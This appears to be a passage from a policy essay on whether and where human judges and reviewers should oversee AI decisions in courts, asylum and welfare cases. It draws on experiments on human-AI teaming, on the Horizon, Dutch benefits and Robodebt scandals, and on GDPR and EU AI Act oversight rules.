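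The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One team ran the same kind of experiment with different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people scored 55%, and people with the AI scored 69%. At identifying birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average.

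These experiments mostly predate current AI models, but newer research still finds that people follow bad advice and reject good advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched their answer to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a correct judgment 38 times. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the errors larger.

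*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets didn't seem more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

The most relevant new experiment for courts concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend about four minutes checking each debt collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 requests that the court had granted and found that six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment, such as a claim filed too late.

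Researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marked whether each requirement was met and linked its answer to highlighted passages in the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and students who had it were 26% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right.

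The assistant alone would have been right about 93% of the time, so the students added only about one percentage point, which could be chance. With the assistant, they caught 17 of 18 cases where the creditor asked for too much, compared with 11 without it, but they caught only one more of the 11 defects that should have stopped the judgment, nine instead of eight. The students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, so busy court staff might do worse. Still, this shows that when people can quickly check an AI model's answer against a document, they can review it without mostly rubber-stamping it or making it worse.

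Evidence from working judges is more limited. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with general training, or general training alone. In a district with the median share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases, while appeals fell slightly. The specific training also steered judges away from open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify, and toward tasks such as improving their own text. The trial suggests that AI can help judges work faster without obvious harm, but appeal rates are a crude measure of quality and don't show how many of the assistant's errors the judges caught.

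### Can oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give agencies an excuse to adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, a frontline official gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the system.

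One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing. The court required a written warning about the score's possible faults and said the score could not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The court praised the score's accuracy and left each judge to work out when to distrust it.

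Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. He doesn't want to let the algorithm decide alone.

The best evidence that reviewers can catch an AI system's mistakes comes from child protection, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its workers a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Most of the errors were mild, so the study doesn't show how workers would respond to a badly broken system. The workers could also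 see the family's records and knew what the caller had said, which gave them a way to notice that a score didn't fit.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In a randomized trial covering 4,681 cases in another American county, teams of about five workers could consult a similar score for some families and not for others. Children's later hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower when the teams had the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall and didn't simply choose those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to think about what had changed in a family instead of searching through its history. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone, though the trial didn't test the algorithm alone.

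So Green is wrong if he means that people can't oversee algorithms, but these studies support his demand for evidence. The child protection workers had relevant information that the algorithm lacked, knew roughly what information it used, and discussed each case as a group. An agency can't assume that one official who sees only a score and has a few minutes to approve it will do as well.

### Horizon, the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt

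Three public scandals show what can happen when officials and courts have the authority to reject a computer's result. None involved an LLM, and only the Dutch one involved a model that learned from data.

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon records, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Parliament had repealed a rule that required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly, so courts presumed it was unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Before the trial of Seema Misra in 2010, her lawyers asked for records that might reveal faults in Horizon, and judges refused to halt the case over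 the records the lawyers had not received. The jury convicted her of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser heard a civil claim by about 550 subpostmasters. He had evidence the criminal courts had lacked, including Fujitsu's internal error records and technical experts for both sides. He found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

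The Dutch tax authority made parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over small errors, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the costs. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which claims to check, and the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Amnesty International found that the officials who reviewed high-risk claims weren't told why the model had flagged them. Parents could appeal against the repayment, but the courts did not examine the model that had flagged their claims.

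Much of the harm came from people's interpretation of the law. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment. It could have read the law differently, as it did in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry criticized the courts as well as the government in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the income they reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If recipients didn't supply other proof of their earnings, the scheme often spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have had unreported income while she was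 unemployed.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that average earnings could not prove a debt, because entitlement depended on what the recipient had actually earned in each fortnight. He also held that the government had to prove the debt and could not leave the recipient to disprove it. He rejected averaged debts in five decisions that year, and other members set such debts aside too.

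| Who reviewed the result | Independent of the agency? | Could they see how the system worked? | Could they reject the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal courts, Horizon | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Mr Justice Fraser, Horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch benefits officials | No | No | In individual cases |
| Dutch Council of State | Yes | Not the risk model | Yes, but upheld full repayment until 2019 |
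| Carney, Robodebt | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the debt before him |

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a theory by Sterz and colleagues that oversight works only if reviewers have the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. Independence helps with intentions, because a reviewer who works for the agency may have savings targets to meet. The judges in the Horizon trials were independent and could acquit or stop a case, but they lacked the evidence. For years, the Dutch court chose not to change its reading of the law, although it had the power to do so.

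Carney's task was also unusually simple, because he could see the arithmetic in the file and compare it with the statute. A judge can't check an LLM's calculations in the same way, though she can check a passage it cites.

### Why the tribunal's rulings didn't stop Robodebt

Carney's decisions settled only the cases before him. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily find them. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public, but it accepted its losses and kept using averaging on other people. Most recipients never reached the tribunal. To get there, they first had to realize that the debt might be wrong and ask the agency to review it, and many paid without asking for a review.

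A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had already received internal legal advice in 2014 that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. The government didn't renew Carney's appointment when it ended in September 2017, after he had served nearly 40 years on the tribunal and its predecessors. There is no proof that his rulings were the reason, but a reviewer whose job depends on the government has less protection than a judge with secure tenure.

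The scheme changed only after Deanna Amato, with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged the legal basis of her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not been enough to establish the debt, and in 2020 it announced refunds of about A$720 million. Carney had first rejected the calculation more than two and a half years before the concession.

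## What do human adjudicators add besides accuracy?

Software could have found the flaw that Carney found in Robodebt's arithmetic, but Carney also held a public office, signed his reasons and may have lost his post because of them. Several arguments for human judges depend on facts like these, and those arguments could be valid even if a model made fewer mistakes than any judge.

### Answerability

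By March 2026, some Los Angeles judges were using an AI program called Learned Hand to draft tentative rulings. This alarmed John Kralik, a retired judge of the same court. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) concedes that judges get tired, have prejudices and make stupid mistakes that a computer might not. But they work in the open and must personally defend their rulings. Appeal courts can correct them, and California's Commission on Judicial Performance can hear charges against them. Kralik points out that a litigant who suspects an AI program of bias can hardly track down its programmers.

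His argument assumes that anyone who uses the state's power against other people should have to answer for it, and that only a person can. The second assumption is only partly true. An appeal court could reverse a model's decision as it reverses a judge's. A model can also give reasons, and Cox (2026) argues that human judges don't provide the kind of explanation people demand of machines, so the demand doesn't favor judges. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the defendant's character, though it seems to have swayed them.

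A court can stop using a model but cannot discipline it, because the model has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose. Judges have these things to lose, but they seldom lose them over wrong decisions. The law generally protects them from lawsuits over their rulings, and disciplinary bodies deal with misconduct rather than honest mistakes. These protections are justified because a judge who could lose her job over any unpopular ruling would not be independent.

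Some American judges also answer to voters. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) asked whether bail judges make better use of an algorithm's advice when they face a competitive partisan election. Judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. They detained more defendants in the period before the election, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

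We can't assume that every kind of accountability improves decisions. A judge who wants to be re-elected has a reason to jail people when in doubt, because voters may hear about a released man who attacks somebody but not about a jailed man who would have behaved. Appeal courts may assess decisions better than voters do, because they read the evidence and the judge's reasons.

People can also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

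One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a key tank, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the backup pumps. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and cut corners on testing valves. Early news coverage still focused on human error. Elish makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people.

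The subpostmasters whom British courts convicted on Horizon's figures were in much the same position, and a judge who signs AI-drafted rulings could end up there too. If she has a few minutes for each draft and can't tell how the model reached it, the public can blame her for a ruling she hardly decided. In a second article, *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik says judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, reason the case through and write the essential parts of the decision. That would give the judge enough control for it to be fair to blame her, but it would also use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

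Courts could instead hold the people behind the system answerable, such as the officials who chose it and the company that built it. They have more control over its mistakes than a judge who makes the final decision, but they would answer for its overall record. An official who has never opened a woman's asylum file could truthfully tell her that the system is right 95% of the time, but if she has lost her claim, she wants someone to answer for her own case. So answerability requires people, but whether one of them must decide each case depends on what we think the losing party is owed.

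### Mercy and the weight of a verdict

In *AI is showing up in court cases*, Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, argues that judging requires feeling the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person. An AI model can estimate how uncertain it is, but a juror also has to ask whether her doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak. By convicting, jurors show that they are willing to take responsibility for the punishment.

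Punishment is harm that a community deliberately inflicts on someone who might be innocent. Chakravarti thinks that whoever inflicts it should understand what that means, and that an AI model can't.

An innocent defendant could reasonably reply that he would rather have the right verdict from a machine that feels nothing. Chakravarti offers no evidence that jurors who feel the weight of a verdict reach better ones. The history she cites also only partly supports her argument. She draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared that judgment belonged to God. Whitman suggests that requiring unanimity gave jurors "moral comfort," because the twelve could share the responsibility. Unanimity makes a conviction harder to reach, but it also makes the conviction easier to live with, which is hard to square with her argument if jurors are valuable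 because they feel the weight of the verdict.

Her best answer is that her argument is about who should decide, not about accuracy. A family may insist on deciding for itself whether to end a relative's life support, even if the hospital has software that chooses well. Similarly, a community might want its own members to decide whom it condemns. This is a serious argument, but it is much stronger for a murder trial than for a benefits claim or a dispute over a building contract. It also has little to do with most American criminal convictions, which come from guilty pleas, without a jury.

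The argument also does not strictly require a human. Neilson reported that Chief Justice Quinlan thinks AI lacks conscious experience. If an AI system had conscious experience and understood what prison does to a person, this argument would give no reason to bar it from serving as a judge. Researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system has conscious experience.

A merciful judge, out of compassion, imposes less punishment than the law allows or the offender deserves. Kralik counts the ability to show mercy among the strengths that machines will never fully copy. The case for mercy is that no legislature can foresee every hardship, so somebody must be free to reduce the ordinary sentence when it would be cruel.

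But judges show mercy unevenly. They respond to apparent remorse, which they read inconsistently, and in the war crimes experiment sympathy seems to have affected even their decisions about guilt.

A defender of mercy can reply that nobody has a right to it. If two robbers each deserve five years and the judge gives one of them three, the other still gets only what he deserves. This reply holds if the judge had a good reason for the difference, or even if it was a matter of luck, but not if judges regularly feel less sympathy for one race or class, because members of that group then serve longer for the same crimes.

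Models might not be more even-handed than people. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, LLMs showed a smaller halo effect than people, meaning one impressive quality influenced their overall judgment less. But they showed a larger virtuous-victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The results also varied a lot between models and between runs.

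A court could set a model to shorten sentences in cases of hardship, and a prisoner who gets out two years early may not care why. However, the reduction would not come from a person who could have insisted on the full sentence and chose not to. Some people think mercy requires that choice, but it is hard to say how much extra prison time is acceptable to preserve it.

### Being heard

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because the person affected takes part in it by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor. Jeremy Waldron adds that this respects people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If only a human can listen to an argument, a machine can't offer this kind of participation.

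Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how fair people consider procedures in which a human or an algorithm decides. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories, in which a man was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail on a drug charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people.

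| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People preferred the human by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second. In the second experiment, they rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision as no less fair than a human who offered neither. That comparison is more realistic than it sounds, since the mid-Atlantic bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing.

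Chen and colleagues expected that a hearing might matter less before a machine than before a human, but they found no significant difference. The gap between human and machine was also not reliably larger in a case about a prison sentence than in one about a camera, even though sentencing calls for moral judgment and ten years of the defendant's life were at stake.

They also tried to work out why people preferred the human. In the second experiment, the belief that John had a better chance to voice his arguments explained only 2% of the gap, and the belief that the judge understood his perspective explained 12%. Beliefs about thoroughness explained 27% and beliefs about accuracy explained 29%, even though the stories described both decision-makers as highly accurate. These percentages depend on strong assumptions. Someone who dislikes robot judges may rate them lower on every question, and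 the analysis can't fully separate that dislike from a real belief about accuracy.

Readers learned from the stories that a hearing let the decision-maker evaluate John's credibility and emotions. Hearings may therefore have seemed fairer partly because readers believed that adjudicators can read people, a belief the evidence on lie detection does not support. The readers were also judging the treatment of an imaginary man, and a real defendant might care more than they did about whether anyone listened to him.

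The preference for humans has lasted, at least when people read about cases. In a 2026 online experiment, 264 people rated a legal decision as significantly less fair when they believed an AI judge had made it. They rated a decision by a human working with AI about as fair as one by a human alone. Earlier research on school admissions, policing and placing refugees found a similar pattern. People wanted a human to have a lot of control, mainly because they thought human control made decisions more accurate, but they didn't much mind if the computer did most of the work.

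People who face a real penalty may feel differently. In a 2025 experiment, participants played a game in which they could be punished for not contributing to a common fund. Serious rule-breakers preferred an algorithm to a human when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Participants generally rated human and algorithmic penalties as equally fair, but they rated a human who chose a lighter penalty as fairer. This gives some support to the case for mercy, though losing money in a game is much less serious than going to prison.

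The results on mixed decisions should worry courts because a human reviewer makes a decision look fair whether or not she catches any errors, so an agency could win public trust with a reviewer who approves everything. A patient chatbot could likewise make a litigant feel heard even if nothing he told it could change the result. Experiments on perceived fairness measure that feeling, but Fuller's argument requires that what the litigant says can affect the decision. A model can meet that requirement, and a judge fails it if she has already made up her mind. But if being heard means that another person must know what happened to you, only a human adjudicator can provide it.

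### A right to a human decision

A United Nations expert has spoken of a "right to a trial by a human judge," according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The law professor Aziz Huq examined the idea in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and found no general justification for it. He preferred a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk of offending go on to offend. Chen and colleagues quote his view that human judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects."

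Huq's alternative suits bail better than most legal questions, because a court can check a bail prediction against what happened but can't check in the same way whether a contract term is unfair. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr argue that computation can't replace judgment where the law rests on values that people still dispute. This happens when technology creates situations the law didn't anticipate, when a standard doesn't settle a borderline case, or when a judge must weigh considerations that can't be measured on the same scale.

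A model can still answer in such cases, and the experiments with judges show that its answer may be more consistent. It is harder to explain why the losing side should accept that answer. A judge can cite an appointment or election under the constitution as a reason. Cox adds that uncertainty about values also weakens the claim that machines would decide better, presumably because people can't count mistakes unless they agree on the right answers.

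The argument that most clearly requires a human adjudicator is about equality. According to a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* on the legal website Jotwell, anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. A model can't meet this standard, however accurate it becomes, because it can't be sent to prison as a judge can. But human judges don't always meet it either. An American citizen who decides asylum claims can order people deported from the United States but can never face deportation himself. He can imagine being in the applicant's place, but that is a weaker argument for human adjudicators, closer to the one about empathy.

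Other reasons for having a human judge could disappear. California's constitution requires judges to be persons, but as Kralik admits, that settles the matter only "for now," since voters can amend the constitution. Public opinion could change too, particularly if people prefer human judges mainly because they think humans are more accurate.

The English barrister Zoe McCallum argued for AI judges in a debate speech at a media law conference in 2026, though she says the speech does not necessarily reflect her own views. In the published version, INFORRM's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), she says AI judges would decide more consistently, show less bias and give reasons that reflect how they really decided. These are mostly hopes about future systems. Her strongest point is about delay, since people who wait years for a human to hear their case have good reason to ask what the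 human adds. The backlog in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales, reached 80,000 at the end of 2025, and some defendants and complainants wait three to five years for a trial.

A defendant might want to give up the right to a human decision and accept a quick one from a machine. If the right exists for his benefit, as an opportunity to be heard, he should be free to waive it, provided that he understands the choice and the alternative isn't years in jail awaiting trial. Vos would allow machine decisions on a similar condition of informed consent. But if the community owes it to itself to have people decide whom it punishes, a defendant can't waive that for everyone else.

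## Where should a human be required, and to do what?

Few legislatures have adopted a general right to a human decision. Most require a person somewhere in the process, often without specifying what that person should contribute.

### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to such a right. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that another law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" also leaves a gap, because an organization can add an employee who approves every result.

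The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by splitting a decision between them. By the same reasoning, a tribunal member who nearly always follows a credibility score may not be the real decision-maker, though the court did not define how much reliance counts as strong.

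Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 to make automated decisions easier to use. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement." Organizations can make most such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, which most asylum claims involve. In other cases, a human now gets involved mainly when someone complains. Robodebt shows the weakness of relying on complaints, since many recipients paid without asking for a review.

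The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose and imposes duties on those it calls high-risk, for reasons that vary by field. *Recital 61* justifies the classification for courts by the possible effects on the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. For asylum, the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* stresses that applicants are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. The Commission's guidance on benefits, *Essential Services*, cites people's livelihoods, and its *Law Enforcement* cites the imbalance of power between police and citizens.

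Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article requires effective oversight but sets no test of it, such as a share of mistakes that overseers must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration and asylum.

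Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An asylum office that installs such a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply to it.

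Chief Justice Surya Kant linked India's national rules to AI's inability to assess witnesses, but the rules were still a draft in June 2026. The High Court of Kerala, an Indian state, had already barred its district courts in July 2025 from using AI to reach findings or judgments, citing privacy, data security and public trust. Brazil bars its courts from some uses of AI, including predicting reoffending from personality traits, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025).

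### Lie detectors under the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI lie detectors at borders and in police interviews as high-risk but does not ban them. Other laws determine whether they are allowed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of a system that analyzes a traveler's words and behavior during an interview and gives the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator." The Commission explains that such a system remains high-risk even if the guard makes the final decision, because automation bias may lead the guard to follow the indicator.

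The Act is stricter about software that infers emotions. Since February 2025, it has barred employers and schools from using such software, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators explained that the software is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that workers and students are in a weak position. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to asylum applicants, yet the Act would let a border guard use software to judge from an applicant's face whether she is lying.

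Human oversight is a poor safeguard against a bad lie detector. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, people who could overrule a program reversed its right verdicts about as often as its wrong ones. A border guard who doubts a score based on a traveler's face can do little more than look at the same face. Until a lie detector has worked on new people in realistic interviews, keeping its score out of the file would protect applicants better than asking an officer to supervise the detector.

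Under the Commission's approach, software that compares written statements can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only highlights word-for-word differences, but not if it labels a difference as a credibility concern. This distinction is useful because an officer can check a highlighted sentence against the original and ask the applicant about it.

### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards. Both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

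1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. They check that the system has summarized their submissions accurately.
3. The system analyzes the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the award.

In early tests, the AAA found that the system resolved disputes 20% to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. Neither figure measures accuracy. The AAA plans to extend the service to other industries and higher-value claims, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, and says it will keep a human arbitrator in every case.

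The parties can correct the AI's summary of their arguments, but they don't see its draft, so only the human arbitrator can correct its reasoning before the award is final. This wastes the knowledge of the people best placed to find mistakes. A contractor may see at once that the draft has confused two deliveries, while the arbitrator would have to find the error among hundreds of pages. American courts rarely overturn an arbitration award for a mistake of fact or law, so an error the arbitrator misses will usually stand. Many California judges already show parties a tentative ruling before they argue. The AAA could do the same with its drafts, though this would use up some of the time the AI saves.

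### Does a live witness justify a human arbitrator?

People detect lies about as well from a transcript as from watching the witness, so the need to observe demeanor doesn't justify limiting the AI arbitrator to disputes without live witnesses. A better reason to start with these disputes, given by Aceris Law, is that they depend heavily on documents, schedules, quantities and contract terms.

The value of questioning witnesses gives some support for the line. Suppose a contractor claims $40,000 for extra digging. The contract requires a written order for extra work. There isn't one, but the owner once emailed, "Go ahead, we'll sort out the paperwork." If the parties submit only documents, the arbitrator has to guess what the owner meant. At a hearing, somebody could ask the foreman who told him to dig, when, and whom he called before renting a second excavator, then compare his answers with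 the phone and rental records. In a documents-only case, nobody asks these questions even if the arbitrator is human, so the parties don't give up any questioning by choosing the AI.

But the presence of a witness is only a rough guide to whether questions would help. Some witnesses only repeat their written statements, and some disputes decided on documents alone depend on a conversation that nobody has asked about. The parties may not realize this when they choose the procedure, so the human arbitrator should be able to order a hearing if a decisive fact depends on an unanswered question. She should consider whether to order one before she reads the AI's draft. Either she or an AI model should then ask the questions, depending on which does it better.

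### Four reasons to require a human

Many of the EU's rules are based on high stakes. High stakes justify spending more on finding mistakes, but they support human review only where reviewers improve the decisions. They can also be a reason to let a model decide. It is natural to want a person involved when a mistake could leave someone homeless, but if a model decided benefits claims more accurately than officials do, requiring an official to decide would leave more people homeless.

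If human judges are reserved for high-stakes cases, somebody also has to decide which cases those are. Vos has suggested that AI might handle "broadly mechanical" decisions, such as the amount of a pension or benefit. News Arena India's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026) objects that a claim that looks simple on paper can have serious consequences for the claimant, and that some citizens would get a judge while others got a machine. Robodebt's calculations were mechanical in this sense, and they were legally wrong.

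A second reason to require a human is disputed testimony, because a human can question the witness. The strongest objection is that many people question badly, as Hartwig's experienced investigators did. So besides requiring a human at the hearing, the law should require that someone ask the witness for facts that can be checked, and give him a chance to explain any contradiction before the adjudicator relies on it.

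A human may also be needed because the file leaves out private information, such as a sister's offer to drive a defendant to court. But most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than an algorithm that lacked their extra facts, so missing information is a better reason to have a person talk to the defendant than to have a person decide.

The fourth reason is the state's use of coercive power, as when it imprisons someone, deports him or takes away his child. Answerability supports a human decision here, and so does mercy where the law leaves room for it. Unlike the other reasons, this one doesn't depend on people being more accurate than models. The strongest objection is still that an innocent defendant would prefer the right verdict. If juries wrongly convicted ten people for every one that a model did, keeping juries would mean accepting nine more wrongful convictions so that a human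 could decide.

That would be very hard to defend, but nobody has shown that a model has such an advantage in criminal trials. Until someone does, coercive power is a good reason to have a human make these decisions rather than just review them. It is a weak reason to require a human in a construction dispute between companies that have agreed to use a machine. The other three reasons support giving people particular tasks, which may come before or after the decision.

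### Matching the person to the task

The table lists the task that each contribution supports, what the person would need, and how a court or agency could check whether it works.

| Contribution | Task | Authority and information needed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Ask for checkable facts and raise contradictions | The full file; power to obtain records and adjourn | Accuracy in test interviews where the truth is known |
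| Private information | Find facts missing from the file and record them | Time with the person; power to add to the file | Outcomes when those facts change a decision, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate |
| Judgment of argument | Decide open legal questions before seeing a draft | Both sides' arguments; power to choose either | Agreement with judges who decide the same file separately |
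| Catching errors | Check an AI system's draft against the evidence | Source documents, enough time and power to reject the draft | Audited overrides; mistakes planted in test files |
| Mercy | Reduce a penalty for a stated reason | Facts about hardship; legal discretion | Whether similar offenders get similar reductions, whatever their race or class |
| Answerability | Decide, sign and explain the decision | Control over the outcome; protection from dismissal over an unpopular ruling | Whether she can justify the result from the file without the AI's draft |
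| Reading demeanor | None, unless a trial shows that it helps | None | Accuracy with and without sight of the witness |

An agency can't learn much from counting overrides. A reviewer who changes 6% of decisions may be correcting the AI system's mistakes or adding her own. To audit her overrides, the agency would give the cases to independent adjudicators who don't know what she or the system decided. It also has to check some decisions she left alone, because those contain the mistakes she missed.

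Suppose a system recommends granting or refusing 1,000 claims, and the reviewer reverses 60 of its recommendations. The auditors agree with her in 45 of those cases and with the system in 15. They also check a random 200 of the 940 recommendations she accepted and find that 10 were wrong, which suggests about 47 mistakes among all 940. The system therefore made about 92 mistakes, of which she corrected 45. She also reversed 15 correct recommendations, so her review raised accuracy from about 90.8% to about 93.8%.

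This assumes the auditors are right. They may often disagree with each other in asylum cases, so the agency should report how often they do and plant some files whose right answer is known.

### An asylum appeal

Suppose the asylum officer had never asked the Ethiopian woman about the calendar. He rejected her claim because she seemed to have said she left home in August, though Italian police took her fingerprints in June, and because she stared at the table. She appeals, saying she fled home after police there detained her over her brother's politics.

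Before the hearing, software transcribes the recording of her interview, organizes the file and highlights differences between her statements. It doesn't score her credibility. Both sides receive the results. A second interpreter listens to the recording and finds that she said "the eighth month," which explains the conflict with the fingerprint record.

The judge who will decide the appeal also questions the woman, after the lawyers do. An AI model can suggest questions, but the judge chooses which to ask. The judge lets the woman describe her detention in her own words, then asks who else was in the cell, how her family found out where she was, and whether she told anyone about it at the time. If the woman mentions messages, the judge can adjourn the hearing so the woman can get them. The judge also raises every contradiction that might count against her. The woman has already seen the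 government's evidence, so these questions rely more on checkable facts than on surprise.

The judge should reach her decision before an AI model drafts any of it. News Arena India reports that judges in Frankfurt decided air passengers' claims and then assembled the judgments from text that an AI system had prepared. It also describes a Taiwanese pilot covering drunk-driving cases, in which an AI system drafted the whole ruling, including the verdict, for a judge to approve or change. Frankfurt's approach suits an asylum appeal better because the judge has to form her own view of the evidence.

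The adjudicator writes both her findings on the disputed facts and the reasons for the result. A model can then correct the language and compare her draft with the case file to find factual questions she has missed. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* exempts this kind of check from the high-risk rules if the system doesn't suggest how to answer the questions. A system that drafts the reasoning itself would be high-risk.

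The judge may not give any of these as a reason for disbelieving the woman:

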